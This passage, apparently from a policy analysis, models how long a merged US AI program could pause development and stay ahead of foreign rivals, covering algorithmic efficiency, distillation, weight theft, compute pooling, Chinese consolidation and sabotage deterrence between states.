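Epoch AI's newsletter reviews this evidence and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. Its author warns that the evidence is poor and that much of the progress people attribute to better algorithms may come from better data.

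### A worked example

Suppose that the leader uses 10,000 chips to train a model, and a follower can use 1,000 of the same chips for the same length of time. The follower can match that model once the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of 10. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, the wait in months is:

12 × log(10) / log(a)

At a threefold gain each year, the follower needs about 25 months to catch up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 needed about 1,000 two years later.

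A follower can shorten the wait by acquiring more compute. Each year, the same money buys about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. If the follower also doubles its spending each year, its compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, which changes *a* in the formula to 2.6*a*. The table shows the wait in both cases.

| Source of estimate | Fall in required compute per year | Wait with constant compute | Wait with growing compute |
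|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 25 months | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have to wait twice as long in every case. These are times to reach a fixed level of capability, so the follower catches up with the leader only if the leader has not improved in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that every developer benefits equally from better methods.

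The evidence doesn't suggest that a closed program could move its rivals from the bottom of the table to the top by cutting off distillation. Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models in a further analysis for the 2025 paper. The MIRI figures are higher partly because they cover later stages of training, which outsiders can improve by themselves.

### Why cheaper AI doesn't close the gap by itself

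Falling compute requirements help the leader as well as its followers, through what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that reaching a given capability costs less each year, so more developers can do it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability each year, which the developer with the largest budget can use to reach new capabilities first.

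They illustrate the two effects with a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can afford a particular capability. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller firm, and finally the individual. By then the large company has moved on to capabilities that the other two can't afford.

On the scale used in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A developer whose compute never grew would gain about 0.3 units a year from better methods alone, though this figure is very uncertain, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. If that developer is 0.3 units behind today, it will reach today's frontier in a year, but its gap to the new frontier will have grown to 0.55 units.

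Better methods may also help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to reproduce an estimate that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from a few innovations that save more as compute increases, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they trained models to a higher standard.

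A startup or university group with little compute would therefore benefit less from new methods than the table suggests, while a well-funded Chinese laboratory might get almost the full benefit. This study's weakness is that it extrapolates from very small models. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues apply their results.

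As budgets grew, the gap widened because the largest companies increased their spending fastest. Outside developers now differ greatly in how much compute they can add. Chinese labs may have public money but face restrictions on buying advanced chips, and American startups could lose access to the hardware they rent.

Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up when a technology approaches a ceiling, a point beyond which more compute adds little. Near that ceiling, the leader gains almost nothing from greater efficiency, while its followers continue to advance. A program that paused for safety would impose a similar ceiling on itself. It would give up the performance effect (better performance from the same compute), but the access effect (the same performance from less compute) would continue to help everyone behind it.

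### Theft can remove a lead at once

Theft can eliminate a lead in a day, while the other channels reduce it gradually. A model's weights, its trained parameters, are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files from the program has its model without having to do the months of research or use the compute that went into training it.

Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups might break into leading developers to steal weights, and cite research on this danger by Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND. Google's threat intelligence group reported in September 2026 that hackers increasingly target AI models and source code, according to CNN. The report is evidence that hackers are trying, but not that anyone has succeeded in stealing a frontier model.

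A state is the outsider most likely to succeed in stealing model weights and the best able to use them, since it can pay for both skilled hackers and the hardware to run a large model. A startup would struggle to use stolen weights openly in the United States. An open-weight developer could do the most lasting damage by publishing them, because everyone else would then have them.

A thief who steals the program's weights gets its current model but not the knowledge and equipment to build the next one, and so doesn't become as good at research as the program. The thief can still run the model as often as the available hardware allows, remove its safeguards, and train other models on its answers without any provider watching. If the model can do AI research, it can also help the thief build a successor. A thief who steals the program's methods must still train a model, but can use those methods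 for every model trained afterward.

The risk of theft also makes an average lead misleading. Suppose a program is 12 months ahead and faces a 20 percent chance that a rival steals its weights during a nine-month pause. If a theft would eliminate the lead, the average lead is 9.6 months, which looks long enough for the pause. But the program would actually have either its full 12-month lead or none. Three more months of lead wouldn't help if the weights were stolen, but better security would make theft less likely.

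### What could a closed program shut off?

A government program could operate in secret, with no public access to its models, no publication and strict rules for staff. The table gives a judgment of how much this secrecy would affect each channel, leaving aside whether the merger itself would provoke more attempts at theft.

| Channel | What the program could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
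| Publication | Stop publishing its methods | Earlier papers, and whatever outsiders publish |
| Distillation | Withdraw its models from public use | Answers that outsiders have already collected, and other developers' models |
| Departing staff | Restrict who joins, and what they may do afterward | Researchers who refuse to join, and the memories of those who leave |
| Theft | Improve security and limit access to weights | Attempts by well-funded states |
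| Independent research | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Growing compute | Reserve American hardware and tighten export controls | Hardware abroad, and chips that outsiders already own |

Ending public access would most affect developers that rely on distillation. They could still copy one another, but the best model available to them would be an outsider's. This would help weaker outsiders catch up with the strongest one, but wouldn't bring the strongest any closer to the program.

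A partial closure could preserve some of this benefit. If the program released each model a year after finishing it, outsiders could distill only capabilities that were already a year old, though they could still overtake those models through their own research. The program would have to protect each model from theft during that year.

Secrecy would take much longer to affect what people know. On the program's first day, its researchers' former colleagues would still know almost everything about the methods their laboratories had been using. That knowledge would lose value only as the program developed better methods, so a program that paused immediately would gain little from keeping its research secret.

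### How long before a capability spreads?

An outsider can be dangerous without overtaking the program. If the program develops a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, the danger grows when many other people have a model that can do the same, even if the program has far better models by then.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the interval before this happens an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society knows what malicious people will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. Preparing could mean helping power companies and hospitals improve their defenses against cyberattacks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment to guard against biological weapons.

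Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Only a few organizations can build the enormous computing clusters that the frontier requires, so governments can realistically monitor it. A fixed capability, however, becomes cheaper every year. She notes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Permanently preventing the capability's spread would require increasingly intrusive surveillance of ordinary computers, and she expects that to fail.

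Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that governments should also reduce the harm AI can do once it has spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their best models for defense, such as by finding security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work as well in biology, where a better model might not quickly find a cure for something a weaker one had helped design.

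The buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it is widely available. A program could extend it by delaying the spread of its models or by giving earlier warning of what they will be able to do. Secrecy helps delay that spread but can prevent the warning. If the program discovered a dangerous capability and told nobody, hospitals and power companies would lose time to prepare while outsiders moved closer to the same discovery.

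Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several dangers arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Better hospital security would not protect anyone if an outside developer lost control of a highly capable system.

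## How long could a program stop work and stay ahead?

A consolidated program could stop work for longer than its calendar lead and stay ahead if the outside developers trailing it relied on copying. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a formula for the extra time in the case of one leader and one follower.

### What happens after the leader stops

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's capability rises each month by:

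a + δG

Here a is the progress the follower makes through its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. A follower advances quickly when it is far behind, because it has a lot to copy, but has to rely on its own research once it has almost caught up.

Suppose again that the program scores 60 points and the outsider 48, and that both gain two points a month, so the calendar lead is six months. Suppose also that 0.4 of the outsider's two points come from its own research and 1.6 from diffusion, which closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. The table shows what happens if the program stops work.

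| Months since the program stopped | Gap in points | Outsider's monthly gain | Calendar lead in months | Catch-up time left in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 12 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 6 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 9.7 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.4 | 12.0 | 0 |

The outsider closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. This would make it hard to judge, during a pause, how much longer the lead would last. If the gap shrank by five points in the first three months and the program expected that pace to continue, it would think it had about four months left when it had nine.

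The calendar lead is even more misleading, because it rises during the pause. The outsider reaches 60 points a year after the program did, so matching dates would give a lead of 12 months even though the program is no longer ahead.

Catch-up time follows from the equation above. After the halt, the gap shrinks by a + δG each month. Adding the constant a/δ to the gap gives a quantity that shrinks at the steady rate δ, in the way that a radioactive material decays. That quantity starts at G + a/δ, and the follower has caught up when it reaches a/δ, so it has to fall by a factor of 1 + u, where u = δG/a. (The ratio u compares the follower's gain from diffusion with its gain from its own research at the moment of the halt.) The time this takes is:

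T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was moving at a + δG, so the calendar lead was G/(a + δG) months. Dividing catch-up time by calendar lead leaves a ratio that depends only on u:

T* / calendar lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

In the example u is about 3.9, which gives a catch-up time of ln(4.9)/0.133, or 12 months, and a ratio of 2.

### Where do the six and twelve months come from?

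Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post that proposes ways for the US government to slow AI development. The post puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes the difference to how much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It gives no calculation, and its authors say the proposals took less than a week's work.

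The first figure has some independent support, since the best available tests put the leading Chinese developers six to eight months behind. On a Council on Foreign Relations program, Chris McGuire said the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 placed it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The one-year estimate has no such support, because no one has seen frontier development in the US stop.

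Gan worked backward from the two figures to find how much diffusion would be needed for both to be true. The answer varies greatly across the AI Futures Project's range.

| Calendar lead | Catch-up time | Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Share of gap closed each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% | 24% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80% | 13% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58% | 7% |

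The 80 percent is therefore a consequence of two judgments. It isn't evidence that Chinese laboratories get four-fifths of their progress from American ones.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* makes a different argument for a high share. The advocacy group points out that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and argues that a regular cycle of copying explains this better than independent research does. But a steady lag fits both explanations. In Gan's model, an outsider that copied nothing and had half the leader's compute would also stay exactly six months behind. It would look the same as a copier with that lag until the leader stopped. The independent outsider would then catch up in six months, and the copier in twelve.

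*America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, the United States might slow AI development worldwide by slowing its own. It calls this speculation and says someone should measure how much of each foreign release derives from American models. That measurement would help more than any other to determine how long a program could stop work and stay ahead.

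*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), provides a rough outside check based on Epoch's index. It estimates that Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the American frontier, or about six months behind when judged by long-term trends. It also projects from the trends that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after its release in April 2026. These numbers resemble Gan's six and twelve, but apparently for a different reason, since Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. The projection assumes that Chinese laboratories keep learning from American models that are still improving, so Chinese models could take longer to catch up if the American models stopped improving.

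### Outsiders that copy and outsiders that don't

If s is the share of an outsider's progress that comes from diffusion, Gan's ratio becomes ln(1/(1 − s))/s. The table applies this ratio to a program with a six-month calendar lead.

| Share of outsider's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 months |
| 25% | 6.9 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 95% | 18.9 months |
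| 100% | Never |

An outsider whose progress comes entirely from the leader's work stalls soon after the leader stops. It keeps closing a share of the remaining gap, but never all of it. Small open-weight developers that train mainly on stronger models' answers probably come closest to this case. An outsider with a strong research program catches up in little more time than the calendar lead. Catching up takes much longer than that only if diffusion supplies well over half of the outsider's progress.

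Gan's fuller version, which uses the companion paper's model of the takeoff period, gives similar results: 9.1 months when diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's initial progress and 7.6 months when it supplies 41 percent.

Compute matters most for outsiders that do their own research. In the fuller version, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even if it copies nothing. It takes less time than the leader took because it covers the same ground with more hardware than the leader had then. For a follower that copies nothing, catch-up time in months is:

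12 × log₂[1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) / κ]

L is the calendar lead at full speed, and κ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles research capacity, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute has a κ of one half. The 4.4 and 6.0 in the next table are Gan's results, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

| Program's calendar lead | Outsider with equal compute | With half the compute | With a quarter of the compute |
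|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 6.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 12 months | 7.0 months | 9.3 months | 12.0 months |
| 24 months | 9.7 months | 12.5 months | 15.9 months |
| No limit | 12.0 months | 15.3 months | 19.0 months |

If an outsider has as much compute as the program, the program can stop for at most a year and stay ahead, however long its lead. Research capacity doubles annually in this model, so the outsider could do as much research in the next 12 months as the program has ever done. The program could stop for less time with a two-year lead over a well-equipped rival than with a six-month lead over one that mostly copies.

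### Why a faster leader gains so little on the calendar

Diffusion also limits how long a calendar lead can become. The limit does not appear in Gan's paper, but it follows from the constant-speed formulas. If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles at the size where the follower moves just as fast, which is G = (v − a)/δ. Dividing by v gives the calendar lead:

calendar lead = (1/δ) × (1 − a/v)

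The second term is less than 1, so a steady lead cannot exceed 1/δ months, however fast the leader moves. In the example, where diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap each month, the limit is seven and a half months. The limit is lower if the leader's speed grows by a constant percentage, because more of the gap is then recent progress that took the leader little time.

Catch-up time has no such limit, because at the settled gap it equals ln(v/a)/δ, which keeps rising with the leader's speed. The table shows both quantities for the example program after the gap has settled.

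| Program's speed | Calendar lead | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 4 points a month | 6.8 months | 17.2 months |
| 8 points a month | 7.1 months | 22.4 months |

Doubling the program's speed adds less than a month to its calendar lead but about five months to its catch-up time. A merger that made American development much faster could therefore add little to the calendar lead, which is the usual measure, and still allow a considerably longer pause.

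The program would have to reduce diffusion to get a longer calendar lead. A steady lead of 12 months requires diffusion to close less than 8.3 percent of the gap each month, and a lead of 24 months requires less than 4.2 percent. Halving this monthly rate, δ, doubles both the steady lead and the time the program could stop work and stay ahead, so the program in the example would eventually be 12 months ahead and able to stop for 24 months.

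That doubling takes time because the gap widens only as the program keeps advancing while outsiders learn less from it. If the program halved diffusion on the day it stopped, outsiders would need only about 16 months to catch up, compared with 12 without the change. If it halved diffusion a year before stopping, they would need about 21.

Gan calculated the immediate effect of several measures in the fuller version of the model, where catch-up time also starts at 12 months:

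- Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises catch-up time to 13.3 months.
- Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months.
- Halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months.

The first two represent restrictions on hardware, and the third represents better protection of algorithms. Gan does not model the cost of any of them. If diffusion ended completely when the pause began, the pause could last about 20 months, according to the formula for a follower that copies nothing. Secrecy that began with the pause could therefore add at most about eight months in this calibration.

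### Slowing down instead of stopping

A program might prefer slowing down to stopping, since it could keep learning from more capable systems while it worked on safety. In the simple model, a leader stays ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion shrinks to nothing as the follower catches up. The follower eventually overtakes a slower leader.

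The outsider in the example gains 0.4 points a month from its own research, so the threshold is about a fifth of the program's full speed. The next table, calculated from Gan's formulas, shows the outcome at each speed.

| Program's speed, compared with full speed | Gap in the long run | Catch-up time in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0 points | 12.0 months |
| 75% | 8.2 points | 9.8 months |
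| 50% | 4.5 points | 6.8 months |
| 25% | 0.7 points | 1.6 months |
| 10% | None: outsider overtakes after 16 months | None |
| 0% | None: outsider overtakes after 12 months | None |

A program running at a quarter of full speed would stay ahead forever, but its lead would be so small that it could hardly stop in an emergency. Slowing down reduces the time outside developers would need to catch up, though more gradually than stopping does. After a year at half speed, the program could stop for about eight months instead of twelve.

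The threshold is much lower in the fuller version, where the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. Research also has diminishing returns to compute, so the leader can stay ahead while using as little as 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. In the companion paper, three American laboratories choosing a pace together would use only 0.06 percent, and a foreign follower would pass them after about 13.6 months.

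The leader needs to do more capability research to keep enough catch-up time to respond to a surprise. If it uses 2.5 percent of its compute for this research, its catch-up time falls as low as 2.9 months. At 5 percent, with more of the rest going to safety research, the low is 4.5 months. Even at full speed, catch-up time drops from 12 months to 9.9 at one stage of the takeoff.

How long a program can stay ahead also depends on when it slows down. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risk is highest and more capable AI could help with safety research. One way is to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe. Gan finds that such a cap cuts the follower's catch-up time to 1.5 months, because it slows the leader just when the follower can draw level.

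### How waiting shortens catch-up time

If both sides stop under an agreement, the gap stays the same, but the time available to respond to cheating still shrinks. Both countries continue to install chips during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed work would have more compute than when the pause began.

The table shows how long a follower would need to catch up, depending on when it broke the agreement, with compute doubling every six months as before. The first column of results is for Gan's main case, in which diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The other two columns are for followers that copy nothing.

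| Months into a mutual pause | Mostly copies | Copies nothing, half the leader's compute | Copies nothing, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 3.26 months | 2.37 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.71 months | 1.22 months |

Catch-up time falls fastest for followers that copy nothing, because extra compute speeds up research but not diffusion in this model. The result for the main case hardly depends on the length of the takeoff period. When Gan doubles that period to 36 months, catch-up time after two years is 5.80 months.

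To stay ahead, the leader has to discover the cheating and resume work before the follower catches up. Suppose inspectors would take ten months to notice a secret project. That would be fast enough if the project started on the first day of the pause, but if it started a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before the inspectors noticed.

More intensive monitoring could make up for the lost time, but only if both countries were willing to pay for it. Using invented values for the costs and benefits, Gan finds that the countries would refuse once catch-up time fell below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. A limit on new chips would therefore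 help preserve a program's ability to respond, even if it didn't change the visible gap.

### How well does the model fit real outsiders?

The model has one follower, but a program would face many. Outsiders that published their work could keep copying each other after the program stopped, so a group of them would slow down less than any one of them would alone. If such a group did twice as much original research as the single outsider in the example, without duplicating effort, it would catch up in about eight months instead of twelve.

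Diffusion in the model is also smooth, with the follower closing the same share of the gap every month. In practice, a follower could seem to make no progress for months and then catch up with a single release. The share might not stay constant either. Outsiders probably copy the easiest things first, so catching up would take longer. But a program that paused its research and kept selling access to its best AI model would give them more time to learn from it.

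Gan's calculation leaves out theft. A theft that closed only half the gap would reduce catch-up time in the example from 12 months to about eight. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against foreign states, so China might obtain new capabilities immediately after the companies do. It suggests that slowing down while rapidly improving security could even produce a larger lead later.

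Catch-up time may also be too strict a limit, because a program that fell behind during a pause could still finish first. In Gan's main calibration, if the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower advances, the follower passes it after a year. The leader still reaches the end of the takeoff period first, at month 39.6, because it resumes with three more years of accumulated compute, while the follower has nobody left to copy and far less research capacity of its own. Losing the lead would matter if the follower could do something decisive while ahead, such as a military operation that the leader couldn't counter, or if the follower had more compute than Gan assumes.

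The largest uncertainty is still how much of outsiders' progress comes from diffusion. The recent pauses at American laboratories have done little to reduce it, because a test would require every frontier developer to stop. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, other American developers carried on, so outsiders could still copy an advancing frontier.

A consolidated program could run that test with a short pause. In the example, the outsider's monthly gain falls by a third after three months if diffusion supplies 80 percent of its progress, and doesn't fall if diffusion supplies none. The program would lose about five points and regain half of them within roughly five months of resuming work. Three months might be too short to detect the change, because models appear irregularly and their scores are uncertain. An outsider that expected the pause could also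 hold back a release to appear slower than it was.

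## How much would consolidation itself add to the lead?

Merging the leading American laboratories would raise the program's lead from weeks to about six months, because its nearest rivals would now be inside it. A merger might also push the remaining outsiders further behind by giving one program the compute that several companies now divide. Forethought's argument that a merger could buy time for a later slowdown depends on this further gain. Its note also lists ways a merger could slow the program down or speed up its rivals.

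### How much compute could a program pool?

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how large a training run a national project could carry out if it pooled private companies' compute and spent as large a share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak. That share, 0.8 percent, comes to about $244 billion a year. Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second estimate, based on projected Nvidia sales in the US, was similar, at 3 × 10²⁹.

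They estimated that a consolidated program could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run at the time and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average power use, but they think the government could arrange that supply.

This is close to a best case, because Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support. They acknowledge that such a large increase would require trial runs, which take time whatever the budget. For their date, they also assumed that a program would begin three years of heavy investment in 2025.

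Their estimate for pooling alone, without any extra spending, is more useful here. Consolidation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, about a year's growth at recent rates. A year's growth in compute is worth less than a year's lead, because better methods also drive progress. On the capability scale in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, four to five times the compute adds about 0.23 to 0.27 units, which the frontier gains in five or six months. That conversion is rough arithmetic from average rates.

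### What faster research would do to the lead

A program could also use the pooled compute to run more experiments, so its models would improve faster. By Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, three equal laboratories that pooled their hardware would work about 1.7 times (√3) as fast as one alone.

In the earlier constant-speed example, the program was six months ahead and gained two points a month. The merger would raise that monthly gain to about 3.5 points. The table shows what would follow if the outsider's own research and the rate of diffusion stayed the same. These figures are calculated from Gan's formulas and do not appear in the paper.

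| Months since the merger | Capability gap in points | Calendar lead in months | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 14.5 |
| 12 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 15.5 |
| 24 | 22.6 | 6.5 | 16.0 |
| Long run | 23.0 | 6.6 | 16.1 |

Pooling eventually adds about four months to catch-up time but less than one month to the calendar lead. The calendar lead shrinks at first, to a low of five months, because the outsider is still repeating progress that the laboratories made at their old speed and has more to copy now that the gap is wider. For most of a year, anyone who judged the merger by comparing release dates would think it had failed.

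With Berg and Ho's larger estimate of four to five times the compute, catch-up time would reach 17 to 18 months and the calendar lead would reach 6.8 months. The gain would be smaller if research depended less on compute. For example, if research speed rose with the cube root of compute, merging three laboratories would raise catch-up time to just under 15 months.

The calculation also leaves out the methods that the three laboratories already learn from each other through papers and new employees, so pooling would probably add less than the formula predicts. However, a merged program could avoid running the same experiment three times.

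### What could slow the program down?

Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic than several companies and possibly less innovative. Anthropic similarly attributes America's strong position in AI to an unusually innovative group of companies, though it is one of them and has an interest in saying so. Separate laboratories can pursue different ideas, so if one makes a poor choice, another may not. A single program could commit most of its compute to the wrong approach.

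In the example, bureaucracy and lost innovation would have to cut research speed by 42 percent to cancel the whole gain and leave the program no faster than one of the original laboratories. A 20 percent loss would still leave a catch-up time of about 14.5 months. Nobody has measured how much a merger of AI laboratories would slow research, but the slowdown would probably be worst in the first months, while staff moved and teams combined incompatible software.

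A rival government could also obstruct the program. Forethought's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. The program would keep the chips it already had but would struggle to add more. Berg and Ho raise the related problem that a war over Taiwan could itself persuade Washington to start a national project.

### Would China merge its laboratories too?

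The Chinese government might respond to an American merger with one of its own, and could gain more from it. China's compute is divided among many companies, so each of its leading laboratories has very little. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. It argues that a country's position depends on how much compute it concentrates in a single project, and that China could catch up or even lead if it did this better than the United States.

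In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts about two-thirds of its 15 percent share of the world's compute into one national effort. By the same square-root rule, a project that grew from 1 percent of the world's compute to 10 percent would do its own research about 3.2 times as fast. The next table adds Chinese responses to the earlier example. All the figures are long-run values calculated from Gan's formulas.

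| Change in the leading project's compute | Calendar lead | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| No merger in either country | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| United States triples, China does not respond | 6.6 months | 16.1 months |
| Both triple | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| United States triples, China increases tenfold | 4.7 months | 7.5 months |

If both countries multiply their leading project's compute by the same factor, the gains cancel out. If China's increase is much larger, the US program would have less time to stop than the separate American laboratories had. The AI Futures Project estimates that America has about five times China's total compute, so a fully merged American effort would still be larger than a fully merged Chinese one. But the leading American companies have 5 to 15 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and full mergers in both countries would reduce that ratio to about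 five.

It's uncertain how much of this response a US merger would cause. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects China to move toward a single national effort anyway, with about 12 percent of the world's compute. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* expects China to have a formidable AGI program by the time the United States starts its own. If these forecasts are right, the United States would face a merged Chinese rival whether or not it merged its own developers, and staying divided would weaken its position. According to The Cairo Review, however, China's leading developers were still separate firms as of mid-2026. An American merger might persuade the Chinese government to combine them.

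Forethought's best guess is that centralizing US AI development would make China speed up and intensify the race between the two countries. It says this guess could be wrong if China lacks compute or if the American merger is surprisingly efficient.

### Does a merger make theft harder?

Better security would add more to the lead than extra speed would. In the example, cutting diffusion by about a quarter eventually adds as much catch-up time as tripling the program's compute. It also adds two months to the calendar lead, while tripling compute adds less than one. If the program halved diffusion, its catch-up time would be about 15 months even after the Chinese project's compute increased tenfold.

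A merger should make security easier in some ways. Forethought notes that a merged program would have fewer security systems to protect, more money to protect them, and access to the government's expertise. It would also leave a hostile state with one target instead of several. If a state has an independent 10 percent chance of stealing the model weights from each of three equally advanced laboratories, its chance of succeeding at least once is 27 percent. A merged program would be safer than the three laboratories combined as long as its risk of theft stayed below 27 percent.

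Consolidation might not keep the risk of theft down. A single program holding the country's best AI would be a far more valuable target, and Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready. A large program could also have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Any spies already inside the laboratories would join the program too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that calls for closer government involvement in securing the laboratories, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all of them. If so, the program would need to find the spies before it gave its staff access to everyone's work.

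Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to stop weaker groups from stealing model weights than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them. If so, the added security would mostly widen the lead over outsiders that were already far behind. The government could also secure separate laboratories by setting strict standards or protecting them itself, so some of the benefit doesn't require a merger.

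### Could a lead be too large?

A rival that feared the program could attack it instead of trying to outpace it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will sabotage any rival's aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

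Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman AI might develop weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and that its rivals could not rely on a promise to use them peacefully. Rivals can interfere because large data centers are hard to hide or bury, the laboratories' security is poor, and a few disruptions could block the supply of chips for months or years. The most likely trigger for interference is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems fully take over AI research and a small lead could become overwhelming.

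In this argument, rivals react to the capability gap, which can grow while the calendar lead stays the same. In Gan's model of the takeoff period, a follower six months behind at the start trails by about 6 percent of the model's capability scale. If it were still six months behind at the end, it would trail by about 71 percent, according to the paper's formulas. A rival government that had tolerated a 6 percent gap might not tolerate a 71 percent one.

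By this argument, a lead can be too large to be stable. A distant follower may give up racing, as Stafford and colleagues' model predicts, but it could still be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also warns that adversaries may be tempted into preventive conflict. It notes that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would be technically very hard to achieve, but foreign governments could still act because they fear one.

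In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace as nuclear deterrence has. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and no single step obviously calls for an attack. Sabotage might also fail, since a developer can rebuild a data center or move its work elsewhere. A threat to attack American AI may not be believable either, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They also question whether the United States would gain a dominant lead, because China has stayed close behind and could steal what it lacked.

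Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need the guaranteed retaliation that nuclear deterrence does. They also argue that vague threats can work. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down the US power grid.

It is harder to settle whether rivals would have time to act and would know when to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals enough time. David Abecassis, another critic they cite, thinks it could take days or weeks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that what rivals can see, such as chips and data centers, probably doesn't reveal how close a project is to its goal. A government that can't tell how close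 a project is may attack too early or too late.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would produce a stable standoff, but weaker reasons to think that nobody would try it, since a state can launch a covert cyberattack without any agreed rules. Even if sabotage only stopped the program for four months, it would shorten the lead by four months, as much as pooling three laboratories added in the example.

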